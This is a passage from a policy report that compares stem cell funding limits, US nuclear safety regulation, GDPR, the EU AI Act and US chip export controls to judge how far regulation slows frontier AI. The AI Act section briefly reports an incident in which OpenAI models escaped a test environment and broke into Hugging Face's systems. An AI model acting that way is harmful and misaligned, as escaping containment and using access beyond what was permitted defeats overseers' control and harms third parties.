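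Before reprogramming existed, scientists could have switched to adult or animal stem cells. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* suggests that Bush's policy probably helped research on non-embryonic cells by leaving more federal money for it. Furman and colleagues also thought switching was likely, so they did not use research on adult and animal cells as their main comparison. Yet in their data, the American share of papers building on that research began to fall in 2003, so any switching by Americans was too limited to prevent a decline.

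### Length, reach and other funders

Most of the American loss came early. The federal limit lasted until March 2009, but American output had caught up by 2007. Researchers needed time to find donors, build separate laboratories and arrange foreign partnerships, but these remained useful afterward. Doubling the length of such a restriction would therefore not double the damage. The gene-splicing moratorium was too short for researchers to adapt this way, but it was also too short and narrow to drive many of them out of the field.

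Countries that restricted the research itself, and not just one source of funding, did much worse. Vakili and colleagues identified ten such countries, including Germany, France and Italy. They produced 11% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, but 28% of those on other stem cells. The group also includes Japan, which Furman and colleagues count among the more permissive countries, so the classification is debatable. Germany produced 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells and 8% of those on other stem cells, a much larger gap than any in the American figures for the whole period.

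Scientists with better access to other funding recovered more fully. The average shortfall at the 25 leading American research universities was 33%, and they recovered almost completely after 2003. Elsewhere in the United States it was 46%, and the recovery was only partial. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006, more than twice what the NIH had spent on human embryonic stem cells the year before. American scientists who worked with foreign colleagues published fewer papers than expected only in 2001.

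Furman and colleagues doubt that private money could replace federal funding so easily in a larger field. A few wealthy donors could support much of American embryonic stem cell research because it cost only tens of millions of dollars a year. Frontier AI already relies mainly on private money, so a similar limit on government grants would barely affect it. But a rule that cut companies off from investors or chips would leave a gap far too large for donors to fill.

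## Nuclear power under tightening safety rules

The limits on gene-splicing and stem cell research delayed scientists for a few years at most. Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that restrictions held back for decades. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected reactors to supply more than half the country's electricity by 2000. They supplied about a fifth, and after 1978 American utilities ordered no new plants for about thirty years.

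Safety rules became much stricter during the 1970s and are an obvious possible cause of the nuclear industry's troubles. Interest rates, weak demand and poor management also hurt the industry, and the effects of these causes are hard to separate.

### Promotion before restriction

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how a 1954 law ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. The law told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a commercial industry, regulate it to protect the public from radiation, and keep making weapons. The country did not urgently need the electricity. Worry about British and Soviet progress, rather than any restriction, had convinced officials that the technology mattered, and in 1953 one AEC commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race".

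The AEC offered research at its own laboratories, subsidised companies' research and waived its nuclear fuel charges for seven years. Liability for accidents remained a problem because private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. General Electric told Congress that it would stop building a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government insurance and capped the industry's liability. It also required public hearings on every reactor application, which later gave opponents a place to object.

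Even with this help, only 14 reactors were operating or under construction by 1962, and they were far from competitive with coal. The boom began after General Electric offered in 1963 to build a 515-megawatt plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money. Westinghouse made similar offers. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, while the two manufacturers lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Concern about air pollution also redirected utilities toward nuclear power, because they expected to have to pay for cleaner coal plants.

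### Stricter rules and fewer orders

The AEC was not ready for so many applications. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Some of this early delay came from a shortage of staff, and some from the difficulty of judging reactors several times larger than any in operation.

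Larger reactors produce more heat after they shut down, so their fuel is more likely to melt through the surrounding structures if cooling water escapes. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the same break that had drained the reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responded with standards that forced some plants to run at lower power. In 1971 it also proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases about 100-fold, and a federal court ruled that the agency was neglecting its duty to assess environmental effects. Congress split up the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which President Nixon hoped would license plants faster.

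On 28 March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted because a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. Very little radiation escaped, but the NRC suspended new operating licences for nearly a year and added requirements for training, inspection and evacuation plans. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 reactors, most of which already had construction permits.

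The Three Mile Island accident can't explain why reactor orders stopped, since the last ones came the year before. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 also came before the accident. This timing is a good argument against blaming everything on the accident, but a weaker one against blaming regulation, because many of the stricter rules were already in place by then.

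Weak demand probably explains many of the cancellations. Electricity use grew about 7% a year in the 1960s, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. A utility that expected 7% growth would plan to double its supply in a decade, but at 3% growth it would need only a third more.

Two New England plants illustrate how much had changed.

| | Yankee Rowe | Seabrook |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a construction permit | 1956 | 1973 |
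| Received an operating licence | 1960 | 1990 |
| Capacity | 175 megawatts | 1,150 megawatts |
| Construction cost | $39 million | Over $6 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | About $220 | Over $5,200 |

Consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1960 and 1990, so in real terms Seabrook cost five or six times as much per kilowatt.

### What safety rules added to the cost

Most researchers compare overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if its owner could build it instantly and pay no interest. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) analysed the overnight costs of 107 US plants. Costs per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. A switch to more expensive designs could explain this, so the paper also examined the four most-built standard designs separately. All four became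 more expensive, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

Researchers divided the cost of one common type of nuclear plant into 61 items. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The people who compiled the cost data blamed a growing number of safety rules, repeated design changes and low morale, among other things, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

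Eash-Gates and colleagues had design drawings for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, so they could be more precise about it. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting construction, another 30% to research and design changes, and about 40% to other declines in workers' performance.

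The first 30% figure is the best available estimate of the direct effect of safety rules, but it covers only the containment building, which made up 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The 30% may be too low even for that building, since engineers changed its design partly to make it safer.

Productivity fell much faster on nuclear sites than in construction generally. Between 1976 and 1987, workers' output per hour fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. The steepest drop came just after Three Mile Island, which suggests new rules were partly responsible. But workers at six plants attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which is mostly a failure of management.

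Overnight costs also exclude interest, which made up about 35% of the total cost of plants started in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those started a decade later. That change would raise the total by 86% even if the overnight cost stayed the same. Interest rates rose for reasons unrelated to reactors, but builders also pay more interest when construction takes longer. A new rule can therefore raise costs through both the extra work it requires and the added interest if it delays construction.

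Some of the increase came before the strictest rules. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a 1968 Atomic Energy Commission report that found costs had risen 15–20% in one year. More expensive labour and materials accounted for about 6%.

Nobody has convincingly estimated how much of the total increase safety rules caused. Even the free-market Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* accepts that the effects of regulation are difficult to separate from those of management problems and design decisions. It says unstable rules were especially harmful because, in the worst cases, builders had to redo work on half-finished plants. The content of a rule may therefore have mattered less than whether it was introduced before or after construction began.

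### Countries that kept building

Reactor costs did not rise steeply in every country that regulated nuclear safety, which suggests that regulation does not inevitably make reactors unaffordable. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and they fell steadily in South Korea, halving after the first reactor in 1971.

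Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that leaving out interest hides the cost of delays. They also pointed out that costs clearly fell after the early years only in South Korea, and that the South Korean figures came from the national utility and had not been independently audited. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, noted that the number of South Korean reactors varied from 24 to 28 within the original study, so some of the costs may have been estimates for unfinished plants. In their own sample of 180 reactors, the median plant cost 65% more than its builders had forecast.

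In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between forecasts and final costs. This objection is correct, since a plant can go far over budget and still cost less than the one before it, but the doubts about South Korea are harder to dismiss.

The evidence for France is stronger. Koomey and colleagues say the official French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, but including them raises the total overnight cost by only 14%, from €73 billion to €83 billion. American costs rose several-fold. According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, from the think tank AEI, US plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident took as long as 13 to 17 years to build and cost up to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

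France and South Korea also had safety regulators, but each had a single national utility that repeatedly ordered similar reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that French costs fell when the same firm built several plants of one model. In the United States, many separate utilities ordered plants, and even plants with the same reactor model differed in other ways. A national utility could spread the cost of adapting to a new rule over a series of plants, while an American utility might have to pay that cost for a single plant.

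American plants also differed greatly in cost, although the NRC regulated them all. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group that published a summary of the 349-reactor study, gives the example of St. Lucie 2 in Florida. It took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, less than a third as much as the most expensive plants.

These comparisons show that a country can regulate reactors and keep building them. They don't show what American plants would have cost under French rules, because none of the studies measures how strict each country's rules were. France's success also didn't last, as its more recent reactor at Flamanville suffered long delays and large cost overruns.

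### Reactor research

Strict rules redirected some research toward safer reactors. Westinghouse spent years developing the AP1000, which depends less on operators because it relies on natural forces such as air convection to cool the reactor in an emergency. However, this required a separate steel shell five times as thick as before, the largest single reason the containment building became more expensive after 1987. The NRC also paid for research on accidents, which produced better methods of estimating their probability, but it didn't always rely on the results. In 1997 it required an extra spray system in a new Westinghouse design even though such estimates suggested the plant was safe enough without one.

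The basic types of reactor have changed little. A Chinese reactor that began producing power in 2021 follows the design of a German one from 1967, and China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows that of one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that Three Mile Island stifled innovation and halted the growth of the US industry.

The industry settled on reactors cooled by ordinary water during the boom of the 1960s, before the strictest rules took effect. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to replace them with fast breeders, which produce more fuel than they use, and even diverted money to breeders from safety research on existing designs. Regulation probably helped keep the old designs in use by making a new one expensive to license. The lack of orders must have mattered too, since a manufacturer that can't sell its current reactor has little reason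 to develop another.

### Attempts to speed up licensing

Under the original US system, a company needed one permit to build a plant and another licence to run it, so it could finish a plant and then have to leave it idle. The NRC later introduced a single licence for both. The first projects to use it, in Georgia and South Carolina, were still very expensive. The owners of the South Carolina plant abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. By 2020 the estimated cost of the Georgia project, Vogtle, had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. Workers on the two sites installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

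A simpler licence wasn't enough to make reactors cheap again. But the industry had built almost nothing for decades and had lost many of the necessary skills, so these two projects can't show how much the reform would have helped in the 1970s.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced licensing fees for advanced reactors, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Licensing times will be easy to measure, but the effect on construction costs will take much longer to appear because companies first have to build the plants.

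### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Governments spent far more on nuclear weapons than on nuclear power, again in response to rivals rather than restrictions. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project during the Second World War because it feared a German bomb, and it developed the much more powerful hydrogen bomb because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

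Treaties have only partly limited nuclear weapons. Five countries had tested one when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them now, though many more could have built them. No country has tested a larger bomb than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. The treaties may have stopped some countries from building weapons, but they have evidently been looser than the limits on American nuclear power.

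Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, because of AI's potential economic and military value. A country that stopped building reactors could get the same electricity from coal or gas, but nuclear weapons have no substitute. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention England's attempts to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

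### Sites, licences and public consent

Nuclear power was also unusually easy to obstruct. A plant can't be moved, and its owner spends billions before earning anything. If a company borrows $5 billion at 10% interest, a year's delay costs it $500 million. Several authorities may each be able to stop the plant. The NRC gave the Shoreham plant on Long Island a licence for low-power operation, but New York State refused to take part in emergency planning, and the owner eventually agreed not to run it. Politicians had public support for such decisions. In May 1986, just after the Chernobyl disaster, 78% of Americans in one poll opposed building more nuclear plants.

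A company can release an AI model without consulting local residents, and can move the model to another country in minutes. But the data centres that train models, like power stations, need land, a great deal of electricity and local permits. Erdil and Besiroglu think the size of these data centres would make limits on training runs above about 10^27 FLOP enforceable until training becomes much cheaper.

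Delay hurts the owner of a data centre less than the owner of a reactor. If a regulator holds back one model, the data centre's owner can still run older models on the same chips or rent the chips to other customers, while a finished reactor without a licence earns nothing. Rules on releasing models should therefore slow AI less than licensing slowed nuclear power, though rules that stopped companies from building data centres or connecting them to the grid could slow AI about as much.

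## European data protection and AI law

European rules on digital technology have affected far more firms than nuclear safety rules did, so economists can measure their effects with data on thousands of investment deals and millions of apps. The best-studied is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It requires firms to obtain people's informed consent before collecting their data and to let them see, correct and erase it. Fines can reach 4% of a firm's global revenue. The AI Act of 2024 covers frontier models directly, but there is much less evidence about its effects.

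### Venture investment after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared how start-up funding changed in Europe and the United States after GDPR took effect in May 2018, using 21,726 deals from July 2017 to September 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% and the average deal shrank by 39.6%.

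INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the final version of the study covered January 2014 to April 2019 and found a larger fall in the number of deals.

| European ventures | Fall in monthly deals relative to the US |
|---|---|
| All | 26.1% |
| Up to three years old | 30.3% |
| More dependent on data | About 31% |
| At an early stage of funding | 34% |

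Investment fell most in data-dependent firms. A general slump in European investment would not obviously have had this effect, so the pattern supports the view that the GDPR was responsible. The timing also supports this view. Deals in firms that sell to consumers fell after the EU adopted the law in 2016, while deals in firms that sell to other businesses fell only when enforcement began. Investors who expected the law pulled back early instead of rushing to invest before it took effect.

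The percentages probably overstate Europe's own loss. If an investor chose a company in Boston over one in Berlin, the gap between the regions would widen by two deals, though Europe lost only one. A boom confined to the United States can't explain the result, because a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar figures. The fall was largest in the first six months, but the data end less than a year after enforcement began, so they can't show how long it lasted.

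In a later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared venture investment in industries that rely heavily on personal data with investment in industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. This controls for anything that affected all European start-ups equally. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a deal or fund one alone.

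If the GDPR had alerted investors to the value of personal data, it should have brought in outside money, but outside investors withdrew. This signal effect was never likely to be large, because Google and Facebook had already shown how valuable personal data could be.

None of this evidence measures research. The median European deal in the 2018 paper was worth $1.42 million, far too little to train a frontier model. The cost of lawyers and data protection officers also burdens a small firm much more than a large one. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a study of 61 countries, which found that firms heavily exposed to European markets lost 8% of their profits on average after the GDPR. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline.

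### The missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by almost a million within a year. They concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of apps and cut launches of new ones by 47.2%.

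The law eliminated apps that would have become popular, as well as unpopular ones whose loss matters little to users, because developers can't easily predict which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the smaller choice of apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%, not counting any value of better privacy.

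The GDPR applies to any firm that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so the study had no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison and relied mostly on changes over time. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had begun its first big purge of outdated and low-quality apps during the same period. More than 100,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, and another half a million disappeared by the end of April, before enforcement of the GDPR began. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters.

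This is a serious objection to the figure for apps that disappeared. The original paper's survey of 650 German developers also suggests a smaller effect, with one in seven saying they had removed an app because of the GDPR. That share may be too low, since developers who had gone out of business could not answer.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. The fall began before May 2018 on both platforms, which is consistent with developers anticipating the law, but also with the app market becoming saturated. Comparing the two stores can't rule out saturation.

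Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline, the result is a poor guide to frontier AI. Thousands of small developers make apps cheaply and most apps fail, so a modest extra cost can deter many developers. But only a handful of companies make frontier models, and each expects to earn billions.

### A French limit at fifty employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied how this threshold affects invention. Many French firms stay just below 50 employees, and the share of firms with patents drops sharply there.

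Firms that don't want to grow might be less inventive anyway, so the economists also looked at what happened when demand rose in the foreign markets a firm already served. Firms usually patented more after such a rise, but the increase was much smaller for firms just below the limit. The economists then fitted a model of the economy to the data and estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. About four-fifths of the loss comes from less innovation per firm, mostly among firms already above the limit or that might reach it. The estimate depends on how strongly invention responds to research spending, and plausible values for that response give losses from 2.9% to 9.2%.

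The limit hardly affected the most important inventions. The drop below 50 employees is barely visible among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most. The extra obligations may outweigh the value of an improvement that would let a firm grow from 49 workers to 52, but probably not one that would let it grow to 200. The rules also redirected firms toward labour-saving inventions.

Other rules seem to discourage radical innovation more than incremental innovation. Vinals Musquera and Brennen report that some firms shifted from radical new products to small improvements after the GDPR. Aghion and colleagues cite an earlier study of multinational companies in which strict employment protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones. The French result therefore depends on the design of the rule, which penalises a small step across a threshold, and doesn't show that regulation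 in general leaves radical innovation unharmed.

Evidence on French labour law and patenting is useful for thinking about compute thresholds, which also impose extra duties above a cutoff. A developer planning a training run slightly above a threshold might shrink it to avoid those duties, whereas one planning to use ten times as much compute would have little reason to. But French labour law imposes a lasting cost that grows with a firm's payroll, and patents are a poor measure of AI research, much of which companies keep secret.

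### Managers who read about AI rules

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, ran an online experiment with more than a thousand American managers in healthcare, transport and retail. They randomly assigned some to read about either a proposed general law on algorithms, their industry regulator's plans, existing laws that applied to AI, or California's data privacy law. A control group read about none of these. The managers then said how many of their firm's business processes they would use AI in during the following year.

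The average answer was about 3.4 processes. Reading about the general law reduced it by about 16%, or roughly half a process. Managers also planned to spend up to three percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy, and less on training employees and buying software. Information about regulation made healthcare managers more likely to say they would file patents, and retail managers less likely.

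All four texts also made the managers rate safety as more important, but none made them more concerned about job losses, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, a later summary of the research. Managers of small firms cut their plans for AI the most.

Even a reminder of laws already in force made managers less willing to adopt AI. The reminder must have worked by drawing attention to legal risks or making managers less certain of what the law required, because the laws had not become more expensive to obey. Clearer rules might therefore undo some of the effect.

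The experiment was not a good test of the signal effect. Every manager, including those in the control group, first read that early adopters of AI were starting to benefit from it, so reading about regulation could do little more to convince them that the technology was important. The experiment also measured only managers' intentions about using AI, and did not cover their actual behaviour or the development of AI. Frontier developers would eventually earn less revenue if they had fewer customers, but managers who hesitated in 2019 may have changed their minds after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

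### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act originally focused on uses of AI. It bans some, such as scoring citizens' social behaviour, and sets strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains.

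The European Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of such models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the stricter duties described earlier, from evaluation to incident reporting, apply. The developer's tests must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

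A developer can argue that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous, and the Commission can apply the stricter duties to an unusually capable model below it. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the code, but Meta refused and said the rules would stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*.

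| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on eight uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

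The postponements come from an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Legislators separated it from proposed GDPR changes, which are still under negotiation, so that it could pass before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun. The timetable for frontier models' duties did not change.

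The Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

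By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute.

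### Where the investment came from

On 11 February 2025, at a summit in Paris, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. The total included the €20 billion for large data centres mentioned earlier. Companies had pledged about €150 billion of it, so most of the money was private.

The Act probably didn't prompt this investment. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and negotiators agreed its main terms in December 2023, so if it had convinced European leaders that AI was important, they would have had reason to act sooner. Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, announced in January 2025 that it would expand its public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. Competition from the United States better explains both European plans. Three weeks before the summit, OpenAI and its partners announced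 Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.

The EU's spending on AI accompanied its AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* presents the law as part of a package with the AI Continent Action Plan and the AI Factories, which give European firms access to supercomputers. Governments often describe separate policies as a package afterward, but European officials did want both safer AI and more of it.

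The EU may also have softened the law to avoid discouraging investment. In the same week as the Paris summit, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive on legal liability for harm caused by AI, and the Omnibus followed nine months later. The official reason for the Omnibus's delays was that the technical standards firms needed were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. That reason is believable, because firms can't easily follow a rule whose details aren't settled.

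Wider concern about Europe's economy probably led to both the investment and the softening of the law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had published an influential report that called for much more investment and simpler digital rules. The EU did not postpone the duties on the frontier models that the new data centres were meant to train, which suggests that the investment itself did not cause the softening.

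### Whether the Act has slowed frontier developers

No published estimate shows that the EU AI Act has slowed a frontier developer, and there is good reason to expect a small effect. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The Act covers models offered in the EU, wherever they were trained, so a developer that finds the rules too burdensome can release its model elsewhere first.

European privacy law can interrupt access to an AI product with little effect on research. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. OpenAI could continue developing its next product during that time.

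The direct cost of complying is also small compared with the cost of training. A developer that spent $10 billion a year on compute and $50 million on complying with the Act would lose 0.5% of its compute even if the whole $50 million came out of its compute budget. That would delay it by less than a day at the growth rates in the first table of this report. Complying also takes the time of scarce safety researchers, which may be worth more than their salaries, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before the law required it.

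A ban on selling a model in Europe would slow development much more, because developers use their revenue to buy chips. The Commission has had the power to impose a ban only since August 2026, so that power's effect on development may not be visible yet. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing about fourfold a year, and METR found that the company's progress had sped up. Such rapid growth could hide a small slowdown, but not a large one.

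The law also has the least influence over some of the work that could speed up AI most. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it is uncertain how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident. A company could use such a model to help design its successors without offering it to European customers, so strict rules on release might encourage companies to delay releasing their best models.

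European developers have fewer ways to avoid the law, so they are the most likely to have lost ground. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and critics often blame regulation for this. Vinals Musquera and Brennen point out that smaller venture capital markets and differences between national legal systems also hold back European start-ups. Mistral, a French company and probably Europe's best-known AI developer, was far smaller than its American rivals before any of the AI Act's duties applied.

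### Staying below 10^25 FLOP

There is no public evidence that a company has limited a training run to stay below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and leading developers clearly have not. GPT-4 probably exceeded the threshold in 2023, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. Frontier training compute is growing 5-fold a year, so a leader that stopped at the threshold would be using one twenty-fifth as much compute as its rivals after two years.

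Companies behind the frontier are more tempted to keep their training compute below 10^25 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in 2028 could match one that needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. A follower could then offer a capable model while avoiding the stricter duties, unless the Commission decided to apply them anyway.

The French study suggests that if developers were avoiding the threshold, models would cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, with a gap just above it. But Aghion and colleagues had data on more than 180,000 firms, while only a few dozen models come near the threshold. Outside estimates of training compute can also easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Even a clear cluster would not prove that developers were avoiding European law, since a company short of money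 or chips might stop at the same point.

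## US chip controls and Chinese investment

US export controls on AI chips are the most common example of a restriction said to have backfired. Since October 2022, the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Critics say this pushed China to build its own chip industry sooner than it otherwise would have. China was already spending heavily on that industry before the controls and has continued to do so since.

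### Chinese funds and American restrictions

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | Sets up its first national chip fund |
| July 2017 | | Publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| April 2018 | Bans sales to ZTE | |
| May 2019 | Restricts sales to Huawei | |
| October 2019 | | Sets up a second chip fund |
| May and August 2020 | Stops foreign factories from supplying Huawei | |
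| October 2022 | Restricts AI chips and chipmaking machines for the whole country | |
| May 2024 | | Sets up a third chip fund |
| January 2026 | Allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Discourages companies from buying it |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented compute and foreign chipmaking | Threatens countermeasures |

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and later beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in China. China published its AI plan two months after Ke's defeat. These matches were probably a stronger signal to Chinese officials than any later American rule, and they had nothing to do with regulation.

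The first American restrictions cut off ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and limited Huawei's access to American technology, partly because it had sold technology to Iran. These restrictions weren't about AI, but both companies relied on American chips. The 2023 paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the two cases as a landmark for Chinese security officials. Making its own chips had long been a top priority of China's industrial policy, and after 2018 it became a top national security priority too.

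Huawei also stockpiled chips in anticipation of tighter US restrictions. In May 2020 the United States stopped foreign factories from making chips that Huawei had designed, but Huawei could still buy other companies' chips until the rules tightened again in August, and it bought an enormous number in those months. Its revenue still fell by 28.5% in 2021, and by early 2023 it expected to sell only 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019.

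The January 2026 rule loosened the controls (Federal Register, 2026). It let officials decide case by case whether to license H200 sales to China, where the default had been to refuse. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and sellers had to show that the exports would not delay American orders.

The United States tightened the controls again on 19 November. Chinese companies had been using data centres outside China to rent chips they could not buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 H200s supply. Most sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because US officials think buyers there may pass the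 chips on. The rule also makes it harder for factories outside China to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports.

### Starting the drive or speeding it up

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls backfired. The Chinese government had long urged companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly refused because foreign ones were better. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, since the United States might cut them off next. CSIS concludes that the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* similarly describes China's chip industry as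 having to advance "on a compressed timetable".

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also argues that tighter controls would speed up China's progress toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so Huang has a commercial reason to argue against them, though his argument could still be correct.

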